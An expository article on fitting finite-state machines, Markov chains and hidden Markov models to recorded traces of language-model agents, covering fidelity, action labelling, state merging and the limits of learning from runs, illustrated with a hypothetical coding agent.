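# How faithfully finite-state and hidden Markov models describe AI agents

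## State-based models and what it means for one to be faithful

A state-based model describes a system by a short list of states and the rules for moving between them. Engineers have long used such models for lifts and network protocols. In the 1990s researchers were also fitting them to neural networks, hoping to replace large sets of numerical weights with a diagram that a person can read and a program can check. Researchers now apply the same methods to language-model agents, in which a language model uses tools such as a file editor or a test runner, sometimes over hundreds of steps. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built finite-state machines with between 7 and 43 states each from twelve public collections of agent runs.

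A state-based model is a surrogate for the agent, which may be a bare neural network or a language model with tools. Each run of the agent leaves a trace, the recorded sequence of its steps. Before fitting a surrogate to traces, researchers have to reduce every step to a label from a finite list, called the action vocabulary. The surrogate is usually far simpler than the agent, so it will probably be wrong about something. Whether that matters depends on what "faithful" means, and people use the word in several different ways.

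### A coding agent with two kinds of "read"

Suppose a hypothetical coding agent, much more regular than any real one, repairs a program in a fixed loop. It runs the tests, reads the file with the failing function, edits it, reads the file again to check the edit, and then repeats the loop. If each step is labeled test, read or edit, the agent's trace is test, read, edit, read, test, read, edit, read, and so on.

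The label "read" covers two situations. A read after a test leads to an edit, and a read after an edit leads to a test. An exact description therefore needs four states, one for each position in the loop, although there are only three labels.

Suppose a simpler surrogate has one state per label, so both reads share a state. In a long trace, half the reads precede an edit and half precede a test, so after "read" the surrogate gives edit and test a 50% probability each. After "test" or "edit" it is exactly right, because a read always follows. Half of all steps come after a read, so its best guess is right on 75% of steps. Its cross-entropy, the average number of bits of surprise per step, is 0.5, compared with 0 for the four-state machine.

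If the surrogate generates its own traces, it has only a 1 in 32 chance of producing three correct loops from an opening test, because it must get five 50/50 choices right. It will also produce test, read, test, read with no edit in between, which this agent never does.

Real traces show the same collapse. Cho and colleagues give the example of a trace that runs user, search, edit, search, execute. Their method assigns one state to all steps with the same last action, so the search before the edit and the search before the execution become one state. They merge steps deliberately, because a tree that keeps every distinct history apart accepts only sequences already in the data. Merging allows the machine to follow new runs, but the machine then also accepts some sequences that nobody has observed.

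### The types of model

Most of the models in use have the same basic structure. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, defines a general sequential machine by an alphabet of symbols, a set of states, a start state, a transition function that maps a state and a symbol to the next state, and an output function that assigns an output to each state. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers from step to step, also fits this definition, but its states are vectors of real numbers, while a finite-state machine has a finite set of states. This shared structure is one reason to think a finite-state machine could stand in for the network.

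| Model | Components | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state acceptor | Alphabet; finite set of states; start state; one successor for each state and symbol; a yes or no on each state | Whether a sequence is possible |
| Moore machine | The same, with an output label on each state in place of yes or no | The output after each input symbol |
| Markov chain of order k | Action vocabulary; starting probabilities; a probability for each next label given the last k labels | How likely each next label is, from the last k labels |
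| Hidden Markov model (HMM) | Hidden states; starting probabilities; transition probabilities between hidden states; emission probabilities for the labels in each state | How likely each next label is, from all labels so far |
| Weighted automaton | A starting vector; one matrix per symbol; a final vector | A number for each whole sequence |

The acceptor only classifies sequences as possible or impossible. A Moore machine can describe an agent that reacts, for example by taking tool results as input ("tests failed", "file contents returned") and outputting the agent's next action.

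The order of a Markov chain is the number of preceding labels it uses. The flawed surrogate of the coding agent was a first-order chain. A second-order chain fixes the flaw completely, because it treats "test, read" and "edit, read" as different contexts. But the number of possible contexts grows quickly with the order. Three labels give 9 contexts at order two and 27 at order three. With 42 labels, the largest vocabulary in Cho and colleagues' data, there are 1,764 and 74,088, and most of those contexts will hardly ever occur in the traces.

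Some Markov chains, called absorbing chains, include states that the process cannot leave. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models each run of a language-model agent as an absorbing chain, with ordinary states for intermediate behaviour and two kinds of final state for success and failure. We can use such a chain to compute the probability that the agent succeeds within, say, thirty steps.

An HMM separates the state from the label. For the coding agent, it would have four hidden states in a ring, two of which emit "read". If someone starts watching halfway through a run and sees "read", the HMM gives each of those two states a probability of one half, so it predicts "edit" and "test" at 50% each. If the next label is "edit", the uncertainty is gone and the HMM predicts every later step correctly, whereas the first-order chain goes back to 50% at every "read". The HMM's hidden states come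 out of the fitting procedure as numbers, and a person has to work out what, if anything, they stand for.

The weighted automaton is the most general of the probabilistic types. It starts from a vector α, multiplies it by the matrix for each symbol in turn, and combines the result with the final vector β:

value(w₁…wₙ) = βᵀ · A(wₙ) · … · A(w₁) · α

This is the same as adding up the weights of all paths through the machine that spell out the sequence, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. If the weights obey the rules of probability, the result is a probabilistic automaton. Marzouk notes that such an automaton can be converted into an equivalent HMM, or the reverse, in polynomial time, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience and does not change which behaviour the surrogate can express.

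### What a state is

A state summarizes the past by grouping together histories that can continue in the same ways. In the coding example, "test, read" and "test, read, edit, read, test, read" differ in length but belong to the same state, because the same sequences of actions can follow both.

Two histories can have the same next step and still need different states. The next step is a read after both "test" and "edit", so comparing only one step ahead would merge them. But the sequence "read, edit" is possible after a test and not after an edit. Such a continuation is called a distinguishing sequence, and finding one is enough to show that two histories need different states.

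John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this idea into a theorem in 1957. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations can follow each. The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that a finite-state machine can recognise a set of sequences exactly when the histories form finitely many equivalence classes, and that the smallest such machine has one state per class. The coding agent has four classes, plus a fifth "dead" class for histories that never occur, which diagrams usually leave out. If an agent must close every file it has opened and can open any number of files, no finite-state machine describes it exactly, because each number of open files requires a different continuation and so there are infinitely many classes.

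The theorem also implies that a surrogate with too few states merges histories that lead to different futures. If it has more than the minimum, some of its states are duplicates, so fitting it takes more data, but its predictions don't suffer if the transitions are right.

In a probabilistic model, two histories are equivalent if they give every continuation the same probability, which a finite set of traces can only test statistically. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) learns Markov chains from language-model agents in this way, using an algorithm called Alergia that arranges the traces in a tree and merges nodes whose observed futures look alike. Two states can have the same label, so the method could in principle distinguish the two reads. Whether it does depends on how much data there is. *ATLAS* used 20 runs per task, which may well be too few to show a rare difference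 in later behaviour.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the agent give the same answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, define it for an automaton and the recurrent network it came from. In simpler notation, for a surrogate S, an agent A and a set X of test inputs:

fidelity = (number of inputs x in X with S(x) = A(x)) / (number of inputs in X)

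Accuracy is defined the same way, but with the correct answer in place of A(x). For a trace, the input x is the history so far and the answer is the next label.

Accuracy and fidelity can differ when the agent makes mistakes. Suppose a network has to accept or reject 1,000 strings and gets 50 of them wrong. A surrogate that is always right agrees with the network on 950 strings, so its accuracy is 100% and its fidelity is 95%. A surrogate that copies the network, including its mistakes, has 95% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A surrogate that makes 50 mistakes on other strings has 95% accuracy and 90% fidelity.

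*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) takes up an older argument by Zhou that nobody should try to compromise between a surrogate's accuracy and its fidelity to the network it models. Wherever the network errs, the surrogate can match the network or the truth, but not both. Someone who wants to replace the network should therefore choose accuracy, while someone who wants to understand it should choose fidelity. If the goal is understanding, a surrogate that outperforms the network is a bad result because it hides the mistakes the person was looking for. This seems right, and it applies directly to anyone who builds a surrogate to audit an agent.

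High fidelity to a model does not guarantee accuracy on the task either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates matched their network's outputs closely but still predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

A fidelity score also needs a baseline. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), a study of small networks trained to imitate larger "teacher" networks, points out that two unrelated models with 75% and 95% accuracy must agree on at least 70% of inputs, because both are often right. The paper controls for this by training a second imitator on an independent teacher and measuring how well it agrees with the first teacher. If it agrees as well as the real imitator does, the agreement comes from competence at the task rather than imitation.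 The same control would work for a state-based surrogate, given a second network trained on the same task.

An automaton extracted from an accurate network can still describe that network very poorly. Wang and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network on simple formal languages, with a few deliberately wrong labels in the training data, and extracted an automaton from each network. All the networks in their fidelity test were right on about 99% of strings or more. The fidelity of the automata was mostly 0.89 or higher, but for one architecture it fell to 0.69 on one language and to 0.40 on another. These figures come from a single trial, so the exact values deserve little weight.

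Both measures are harder to define for an agent that acts in an environment. There is often no single correct action, so some measure of success at the task replaces accuracy. Bewley stresses that fidelity depends on whether it is measured in the situations the agent meets, those the surrogate would meet if it were in control, or a few that matter most. The first two sets differ because a single different action leads to a different next situation, and later situations can differ even more. In car-driving experiments that Bewley cites, the largest decision trees scored over 99.9% on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

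Language-model agents usually choose at random among several plausible actions, so checking only whether a surrogate predicts the same action is too crude. Suppose that after a certain history the agent edits 70% of the time and tests 30% of the time. A surrogate that predicts 90% and 10% has the same most likely action as the agent, so it scores perfectly when only the most likely actions are compared. A second surrogate that predicts 50% and 50% has no single most likely action. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far the predicted probabilities are from the agent's, is 0.22 for the first surrogate and 0.12 for the second. Stanton and colleagues report both kinds of measure, and comparing probabilities is more reliable for an agent that chooses at random.

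### Three claims of rising strength

Calling a surrogate faithful can mean that it matches the agent's recorded behaviour, that it also matches the agent's behaviour on unrecorded inputs, or that its states correspond to something inside the agent.

**Recorded behaviour.** This kind of faithfulness is tested by comparing the surrogate with the traces. One measure is replay fitness, the share of a trace's steps that the surrogate permits. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* applies goodness-of-fit checks to its chains. A surrogate that memorises every trace can pass such a comparison, as can one that permits everything, though both are useless. The one-state-per-label surrogate of the coding agent also permits every step of the real trace, and only its probabilities show that it is unfaithful.

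**New inputs.** Suppose the four-state machine perfectly fits every recorded run of the coding agent, but all the runs come from projects that have tests. The fit doesn't show what the agent does in a project without tests, and more runs of the same sort would not help. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in a simple recurrent network that they had trained to perform well on short strings. They took 200-symbol strings that both the network and the correct automaton accepted, and searched for a one-symbol change that would make the network reject the string while the automaton still accepted it. On one language, they found such a change for about 96% of the strings, even though a surrogate identical to the correct automaton would have matched the network closely on short strings.

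Other kinds of simplification have a similar problem. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared networks with reduced versions of themselves, made for instance by keeping only the main directions in some of their internal representations. The reduced versions behaved like the originals on familiar data but less so on unfamiliar data, including code in programming languages absent from training. They often did worse than the originals there, so someone relying on them would have underestimated the networks. Testing the second claim therefore requires inputs chosen to differ from the record, preferably ones on which the surrogate is likely to fail.

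**Internal states.** A surrogate can pass both kinds of test and still have the mechanism wrong. The coding agent may store a variable that marks whether the last read came before or after an edit, or it may work out each action afresh from the full transcript. Its outward behaviour would be the same either way. The four states might even mostly reflect the agent's surroundings. Cho and colleagues built one machine from the traces of four different language models on a customer-service benchmark, and found that it permitted every step of all four. They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the pattern of behaviour more than the model does. If so, the machine's states are weak evidence about the inside of any one of the four models. The same caution applies to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, who describe their method as inferring hidden states in the agent's decision-making, because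 their traces record actions and the environment's responses, which are behavioural evidence.

Philosophers know this as the problem of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. An early answer required a mapping from the system's states to the model's states that makes their transitions match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that the model's causal structure has to be a simplified version of the system's. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a testable version of this requirement. It uses one map from the network's internal states to the states of a surrogate model, and another from changes in the surrogate to changes in the network. The network and the surrogate should then agree both on ordinary inputs and after corresponding changes to their internal variables.

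To test this in the coding agent, a researcher finds the internal activity that supposedly encodes "read after a test", replaces it with the activity for "read after an edit", and leaves the transcript unchanged. If the agent now runs the tests instead of editing, that is some evidence that the state exists inside the agent. If nothing changes, the surrogate may still predict the agent very well, but its states describe the agent's behavior rather than its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this as an open difficulty for interpretable surrogates in general, since a surrogate may contain features and circuits that the original network lacks.

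## Choosing what to model and which actions to distinguish

Before fitting a surrogate, the modeler has to decide which system it describes and which steps get the same label. Both choices limit what the surrogate can get right, and collecting more traces does not correct a bad choice.

### The agent's policy or the whole loop

A surrogate can describe either the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, or the closed loop, the agent and its environment running together. A policy surrogate takes tool results and user messages as input and predicts only the agent's actions, while a loop surrogate predicts the whole trace, including what the tools return.

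Suppose the hypothetical coding agent stops when the tests pass and otherwise continues its loop, and 30% of its test runs pass. A loop surrogate then moves from "test" to "stop" with probability 0.3 and predicts an average of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, test runs per repair. If the same agent gets easier bugs and 60% of its test runs pass, the true average falls to about 1.7, so the loop surrogate is wrong even though the agent hasn't changed. A policy surrogate has two rules (a failed test leads to a read, a passed test leads to a stop), and both still hold. But it can't predict the length of a repair without a model of the tests.

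Recorded traces show the agent only as it interacts with its environment. If no test passed in any recorded run, the traces contain no evidence of what the agent does after a pass. Some regularities in traces also come from the environment. In an airline customer-service benchmark that Cho and colleagues studied, only a user message can follow a text message from the agent, because the user has to reply before the agent can call a tool. The surrogate predicts this step perfectly only because the benchmark requires it. Such rules may partly explain why one machine could replay the traces of four different language models.

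Forced steps also make a surrogate look better than it is. If every second step is a forced reply, and each of the agent's own choices carries one bit of surprise, the cross-entropy over the whole trace averages only 0.5 bits per step. Measuring how well a surrogate predicts the agent therefore requires scoring the agent's own steps separately.

Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, model the loop between an agent and its environment as a probability distribution over finite traces of observation-action pairs. If the environment's responses have definite probabilities, a finite surrogate of the loop is a Markov chain. If nobody knows how a tool will behave, they use a Markov decision process, which leaves some choices open and gives a best and a worst case over them. For example, with a pass rate anywhere between 30% and 60%, the coding agent would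 need between 1.7 and 3.3 test runs on average.

The loop is the right thing to model for a question like "how often does this agent finish within thirty steps on tasks like these?" A policy surrogate is more likely to work for a question about the same agent with different tools or tasks, but only for the kinds of observation that its traces include.

### How much the agent can remember

Koohestani and colleagues sort agents into three classes by the information that can persist from one step to the next. They illustrate the classes with an agent that books flights.

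| Persistent memory | Example | Set of possible traces | Matching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | The agent fills fixed slots for destination, date and budget | Regular (a finite-state machine can recognise it) | Finite Markov chain or decision process |
| A stack | The agent interrupts the booking to check a calendar, then returns to where it was | Context-free (recognising it may take a stack) | Finite states plus a stack |
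| Unbounded, with free reading and writing | The agent collects notes without limit and rereads them in any order | Recursively enumerable (a program can list it) | No finite model in general, unless someone limits the runs or accepts an approximation |

The class of model determines which questions about the agent can be answered by computation. For a Markov chain with bounded memory, analysts can find the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state by solving a set of linear equations. They can also compute reachability for models with a stack, but no general procedure can tell whether two such models permit the same traces. With unbounded memory, no general procedure can even decide whether the agent ever reaches a given state.

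An agent's class depends on the memory limit its software enforces, not on the name of the software framework. An agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls has bounded memory if it can look back only a fixed distance, and unbounded memory if it can keep adding notes and reread them at will.

In practice every deployed agent has some limit on steps, tokens or storage, and Koohestani and colleagues note that such limits make the set of possible runs finite. Bounded memory therefore guarantees that some finite-state description exists. But a context window of 100,000 tokens, with 50,000 possible tokens in each position, can hold about 10^470,000 different texts, so this guarantee doesn't show whether a description with twenty states comes close.

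### Finite agents that store memory outside themselves

A finite-state reactive agent is a deterministic machine with finitely many states that produces one action for each observation. Engineers call it a Mealy machine. We can say exactly which behaviours such an agent can have, where a behaviour is a rule that assigns a sequence of actions to every sequence of observations. The behaviour has to meet three conditions:

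- It gives exactly one action per observation.
- Later observations never change earlier actions.
- The observation histories fall into finitely many classes, where two histories are in the same class if the same later observations always lead to the same later actions.

This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem with actions in place of yes-or-no answers. As in the original theorem, each class serves as a state, because the class and the next observation together determine the next action and the next class.

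For example, an agent that writes a progress note every fifth step needs five states. If it writes notes at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, no finite number of states is enough, because the agent has to count ever longer gaps.

The theorem limits only the memory inside the agent. The closed loop of agent and environment is finite-state if the environment also has finitely many states, but an environment that can store unlimited amounts of the agent's writing and return it later does not. A finite controller with an unlimited notebook can do anything a Turing machine can, using the notebook as the tape. Koohestani and colleagues make the same point about teams. Three agents with four states each and no shared store have at most 64 joint states, not counting the record of whose turn it is. If they share an unbounded store, the team belongs to the unbounded class, although each agent still has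 only four states.

Coding agents often face this problem because their job involves writing files. Suppose an agent writes a list of broken functions to a file, one entry per step. It then reads the list, repairs the top function, deletes its entry, and repeats until the list is empty. The controller needs only a few states, but the trace contains exactly as many repairs as entries, however long the list is, and no finite-state model of the loop can guarantee that match.

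Suppose the lists average five entries, and someone fits a first-order chain to the labels "note", "repair" and "stop". One repair in five is the last in its run, so the chain stops after each repair with probability 0.2. After five notes, the chain produces exactly five repairs with probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8%, whereas the agent always makes exactly five.

A policy surrogate avoids this problem if its inputs include whether the list is empty. The agent makes another repair when the list is not empty and stops when it is empty, so a few states describe the agent exactly. Predicting a whole run still requires a model of the file, but the file can now be modeled as part of the environment, which may be easier.

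### Ways to turn steps into labels

A raw step can be a long command followed by pages of output, and its action label preserves very little of that detail. In Cho and colleagues' method, the surrogate has one state per label plus a start state, so choosing the labels also determines the states.

The simplest label is the name of the tool. Cho and colleagues use the function name when a step contains a tool call, then look for action tags or command words, and otherwise use the speaker and the message's content type. This method is easy to apply and repeatable, but it discards the tool call's arguments. In SWE-smith, a collection of coding runs, one of the nine labels is "bash", which covers every shell command from listing a directory to deleting it. In Mind2Web, a collection of web-browsing demonstrations, one of the seven labels is "click", which does not record what was clicked.

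Hand-written rules can recover some of this. Cho and colleagues grouped the raw commands in SWE-agent, another collection of coding runs, into categories such as search, navigate, edit and execute. The result depends on which differences the designer thinks matter. "Execute", for instance, doesn't separate a test run from a run of any other program. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling needs knowledge of each domain, and leave finding labels automatically to future work.

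*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system for sorting millions of agent steps into categories. The system includes rules that search the text for patterns. A step takes the label of the first pattern it matches, so the order of the rules can change its label. A step that matches no pattern stays unlabelled. This is harmless in an overview, but a surrogate needs an unbroken sequence. If the modeller drops the unlabelled steps, steps that were separated become adjacent, and the surrogate learns transitions that never happened. Giving the unlabelled steps a label such as "other" prevents this.

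Clustering needs no categories in advance. Taxi can convert each step to an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar numbers, and group nearby steps. Every step with an embedding gets a cluster, but Dar warns that long steps cluster badly because they may contain long stretches of code irrelevant to the distinctions of interest. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* clusters either embeddings or simple features such as the tool type, an error code and whether the step is a retry. It chooses the number of clusters using a score that is higher when clusters are tight and well separated.

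Neither procedure uses information about what happens next. The coding agent's two reads open the same file and differ by a few edited lines, so they would very probably be put in the same cluster, although they lead to different actions. Clustering discards differences that have little effect on the text, and these can include the one that determines the next step.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use a language model to label steps by meaning. The model first proposes categories for the actions and observations in all the runs, then merges categories that mean the same thing, and finally labels the action and the observation in every step. The observation label records how useful the output was and what it concerned. Because the labels cover both actions and observations, the resulting surrogate describes the loop between the agent and its environment. The method deliberately omits low-level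 detail, but it stores the most frequent concrete commands behind each action label so that a reader can check what the label covers.

The third stage is risky because the labelling model gets the full run at once. It could label a read "checking the edit" because a test comes next. A surrogate would then predict the test very well from a label that already depends on it. For prediction, the labelling model should probably get only the steps up to the one it is labelling.

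People usually revise a vocabulary several times, so it also matters how easily the steps can be relabeled. Dar's comparison of the methods shows that pattern rules and clusters take little compute to reapply when the categories change, while a language model has to process the steps again. Taxi also offers cheaper models that choose between written category definitions, with "none of these" as an option, but Dar still calls this method experimental. A sensible compromise is to discover categories by clustering, read examples from the middle and edges of each cluster, and then write rules for the categories that turn out to be real.

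### Why merging states spoils a Markov chain

In a Markov chain the next state depends only on the present one. If someone sorts the states into groups and records only the groups, the new sequence usually lacks this property. It is sure to keep it, from any starting point, only if the chain is *lumpable* with respect to those groups. This means that for any two groups B and C, every state s in B has the same total probability of moving into C:

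Σ P(s, t), summed over all t in C, is the same for every s in B

Merging the original coding agent's two reads breaks the condition, because the probability of moving to "edit" is 1 from the read after a test and 0 from the read after an edit.

The merged chain implies that half of all tests are followed by another test two steps later, which never happens in the real traces. Comparing the two-step frequencies in the traces with those the chain implies is an easy way to find such problems.

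The 50% can also change while the agent stays the same, because it is an average over two situations, weighted by how often each one occurs in the data. If every recorded run started with a test and ended at the second edit, two of the three reads in each run would precede an edit, and the same agent would appear to edit after 67% of its reads.

Some merges do satisfy the condition, but a vocabulary can pass every check of the Markov property by discarding a distinction that somebody cares about. Suppose we merge "test" and "edit" into a single label, "act", and also merge the two reads. Every act then leads to a read and every read leads to an act, so the merged sequence is exactly Markov and fully predictable, but we can't tell from it whether the agent ever runs the tests.

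For agents with bounded memory, Koohestani and colleagues use a weaker condition than lumpability: two configurations of the agent can share a state if they permit the same moves for every observation. The coding agent's two reads don't meet even this condition. A less regular agent might edit after 90% of the first kind of read and 10% of the second, and otherwise run the tests. Both reads then permit both moves, so the condition is met, and the merged surrogate permits the right set of traces. But it gives edit a probability of 50% after every read, which is wrong for both kinds, so risks estimated from the surrogate can be wrong too.

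When a merge fails, the modeller can split the label, use a longer context, or keep the merged label and add hidden states. A second-order chain is enough for the original coding agent. If the agent could read any number of files in a row, no chain of fixed order would be enough, because the last test or edit could be arbitrarily far back.

### Checking the vocabulary by refining it

If the previous two labels predict the next one better than the previous label alone, some labels may be too coarse. On SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues estimate that the uncertainty about the next label is 1.06 bits given the previous label and 0.80 bits given the previous two. They rightly stress that the last action accounts for most of what is predictable, but the second label removes about a quarter of the remaining uncertainty, so at least some labels cover situations that the agent treats differently. Small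 differences in these estimates mean little, since on Mind2Web adding the second label raises the estimate from 0.74 to 0.79 bits, and extra context can't make a sequence harder to predict.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* makes this a formal test by using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each free parameter. If the second-order chain scores better, the paper advises splitting the traces into more uniform segments, choosing new features, or concluding that this type of model doesn't suit the data.

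When the vocabulary is large, the test can easily miss a problem for lack of data. With the coding agent's three labels, a second-order chain has 12 more parameters than a first-order one, and the test detects the merged reads after about 35 steps. With 42 labels, the difference is 70,602 parameters if we count every possible context. If the extra context saved 0.26 bits per step, as on SWE-agent, it would take about 390,000 steps for the test to select the second-order chain.

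A more direct check is to split some labels, refit the surrogate and see what changes. Finer labels give the surrogate more to predict, which tends to raise the bits per step, so both versions should be scored on the original labels. For the finer version, this means adding up the probabilities of the labels split from each original one. The scoring should use runs that neither version was fitted to.

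For the coding agent, we might split "read" by whether the file has changed since the last test. The cross-entropy on the original labels then falls from 0.5 bits to 0. If we split "read" by the time of day instead, it stays at 0.5. A split that doesn't change the cross-entropy rules out only that distinction, and a different split could still lower it. Splitting a label at random is a useful control because it shows how much the cross-entropy changes when the extra labels carry no information.

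Cho and colleagues ran a version of this check with four levels of detail. The surrogates permitted at least 99.9% of steps at every level, but this is weak evidence, since a coarse vocabulary makes almost everything permissible. They also tested how well the surrogates helped predict which runs would fail. On ten of the twelve datasets, their usual labels did at least as well as labels that record only who is speaking. The difference was large on only four datasets, where the coarse version had three labels or fewer. They conclude that the results are robust to the choice of labels. However, in the two datasets for which they report every level, the three finer levels were identical, so the check there mostly shows the effect of coarser labels and doesn't show what would happen if, say, "bash" were split by command.

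The conclusions need checking as well as the predictions. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the coding agent always reads a file before editing it. With the labels "read" and "edit", every edit in the traces follows a read, so the surrogate supports the claim. Adding file names to the labels may show that the agent sometimes edits a file it hasn't read. The claim would then be false, even if adding the names didn't improve the surrogate's predictions of the original labels.

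## Building a model from recorded runs

Once every step has a label, a trace is a sequence of symbols from a short list. The modeller then has to choose the surrogate's states and estimate its probabilities. Some methods fix the states in advance and count what follows each one. Others start with a separate state for every history in the data and merge similar states. Still others assume hidden states and adjust the model's probabilities to make the recorded traces more likely.

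### Counting transitions

In a Markov chain of order k, the state is the last k labels. To fit the chain, the modeller puts a start marker in front of every trace, counts how often each label follows each state, and divides each count by the total for that state. In 200 steps of the hypothetical coding agent, there are 100 reads, 50 followed by an edit and 50 by a test.

Raw counts have a serious problem. A step that never occurs in the data gets probability zero, and if it turns up even once in a new trace, the cross-entropy is infinite. The usual fix is to add a small constant α to every count:

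P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + α) / (C(q) + α · m)

Here C(q, a) is the number of times label a follows state q, C(q) is the total for state q, and m is the size of the action vocabulary. With α = 1, the value that Cho and colleagues use, an edit after a read gets a probability of 51/103, or 49.5%. A read after a read, which this agent never produces, gets 1/103, or about 1%.

This smoothing changes the estimates a lot for rare states but very little for common ones. Suppose the vocabulary has 24 labels and a certain state always leads to the same one. After 1,000 visits, the estimated probability of that label is 1,001/1,024, or 98%, which gives a surprisal of 0.03 bits. After one visit, the estimate is only 2/25, or 8%, and the surprisal is 3.6 bits. A surrogate with thousands of rarely visited states can therefore predict badly even if all its states are correct.

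That is the main argument against simply raising the order. One compromise is to vary the context length, so that the surrogate uses a long context if that context is common in the traces and a shorter one otherwise.

Counting takes one pass through the data and always gives the same result for the same traces. We can also work out how many runs it needs. If a transition appears in a share p of all runs, the chance that N independent runs all lack it is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). For r such transitions, the chance of missing at least one is at most r times as large. Cho and colleagues use this to show that the following number of runs finds every transition with probability at least 1 − δ:

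N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

For the 51 transitions of the SWE-agent machine, with p = 1% and δ = 5%, that comes to 693 runs. The guarantee covers only transitions that occur in at least 1% of runs. A transition that occurs in one run in a thousand has a 50% chance of being absent from all 693, which is a problem for an auditor, who may care most about rare steps.

### Merging the branches of a prefix tree

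State merging derives a model's states from the traces. The modeller first builds a prefix tree, which starts at a root and adds a branch whenever a trace departs from all earlier ones. Each node stands for one distinct history. An unmerged tree permits only recorded sequences. In the SWE-agent data, 2,000 runs follow 1,730 different paths, so many new runs would reach a step for which the tree has no branch. Merging two nodes pools their outgoing branches. The methods differ in how they choose which nodes to merge.

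Cho and colleagues merge all nodes that have the same last action label and add up their counts, so the coding agent's two reads become one state. They then drop any transition that occurs only once in the whole collection of runs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

**k-Tails**, a method from 1972, merges two nodes if the same sequences of up to k labels follow both. For the coding agent, k = 1 keeps the two reads separate, because one leads to an edit and the other to a test. But it merges the node after "test" with the node after "edit", since a read follows each. With k = 2, those nodes also stay separate, because "read, edit" follows the first and "read, test" follows the second. The result is the correct ring of four states, if we ignore the last steps of each trace, where too few labels remain to compare.

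Real traces are more varied, and a single unusual continuation stops k-Tails from merging two nodes. On an airline customer-service benchmark, Cho and colleagues got 18 states when they merged by last action, 38 with k-Tails at k = 1, and 732 at k = 2. Raising k from 1 to 2 also reduced the share of steps in unseen runs that the k-Tails machine permitted from 97% to 77%.

**Alergia.** Instead of asking whether the same continuations occur, Alergia compares how often they occur. Suppose a label follows f₁ of the n₁ visits to one node and f₂ of the n₂ visits to another. Alergia treats the nodes as different if

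|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ · ln(2/ε)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

It then repeats the comparison for the nodes that come after them. Alergia merges more readily when the constant ε is smaller. With ε = 0.005, the setting in Cho and colleagues' comparison, the first factor is 1.73. The coding agent's two reads lead to an edit 100% and 0% of the time, so Alergia separates them once each node has 12 visits. If the shares were 90% and 10%, each node would need 19 visits, and for 60% and 40%, each would need 300. With the 20 runs per task in *ATLAS*, Alergia at this setting would detect the 90/10 difference only at nodes that almost every run reaches.

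Cho and colleagues found that Alergia's models permit nearly the same share of steps as their own machines but have up to six times as many states, for example 149 instead of 25 on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark. They consider the extra states a drawback, because with more data Alergia splits states that permit the same steps with different probabilities. But those splits are desirable for anyone who wants accurate probabilities. Their table of prediction results omits Alergia, so it doesn't show whether the extra states improve next-step prediction.

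### Why recorded runs cannot identify the true machine

Recorded runs contain examples of what the agent does but none of what it cannot do, which limits what any fitting method can achieve.

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no single learner can identify every finite-state machine from the sequences the machine permits. In his setting, the learner receives these sequences one at a time, in any order, and each one eventually appears. After every sequence, the learner names a machine. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

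We can see why with the coding agent, which might have a cap on the number of repair loops per run or no cap. Suppose a learner can identify the agent in every one of these cases. We show it only one-loop runs until it guesses "exactly one loop", which it must eventually do because that could be the truth. Then we add two-loop runs until it guesses "one or two", then three-loop runs, and so on. The full list of runs contains every number of loops, so it is a valid presentation of the agent with no cap, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on that agent.

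EDSM and RPNI, two algorithms in Cho and colleagues' comparison, are designed to use a list of forbidden sequences, but the traces contain none. EDSM merged everything into a single state that permits any sequence, while RPNI left 59,510 states on SWE-agent. Textbook RPNI merges states unless a forbidden sequence prevents it, so it should also have produced a single state. Its huge models are therefore probably due to a cautious implementation and a two-minute time limit, which runs on most of the datasets reached.

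Gold's theorem does not rule out success on a narrower class of machines. If we already know that the permitted next steps depend only on the last label, there are finitely many label pairs to find, and each will eventually turn up. This restriction makes the problem tractable. Cho and colleagues credit the small vocabularies of agents, but a small vocabulary is not enough, since the argument about loops works even with a single label. They acknowledge that they recover only the pairs of labels that occur next to each other, not the process that generated the traces.

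Frequencies also help, because the absence of a behavior from many independent runs is evidence that it is rare. If an agent skips the tests in 10% of its runs, the chance that it never does so in 100 independent runs is about 0.003%. With enough independent runs from a fixed source, a method like Alergia can converge on the right probabilistic machine, if that machine has finitely many states and the current state and label together determine the next state. But nobody can tell from the runs alone whether it has converged yet.

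### Fitting a hidden Markov model

Sometimes the labels don't show what the agent's next step depends on. Suppose an agent reads files in pairs, each source file followed by its test file, and stops with probability ½ after each pair. Its traces contain only reads, always an even number of them. A hidden Markov model with two states, both emitting "read", describes this exactly. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 either returns to state 1 or ends the run, with probability ½ each.

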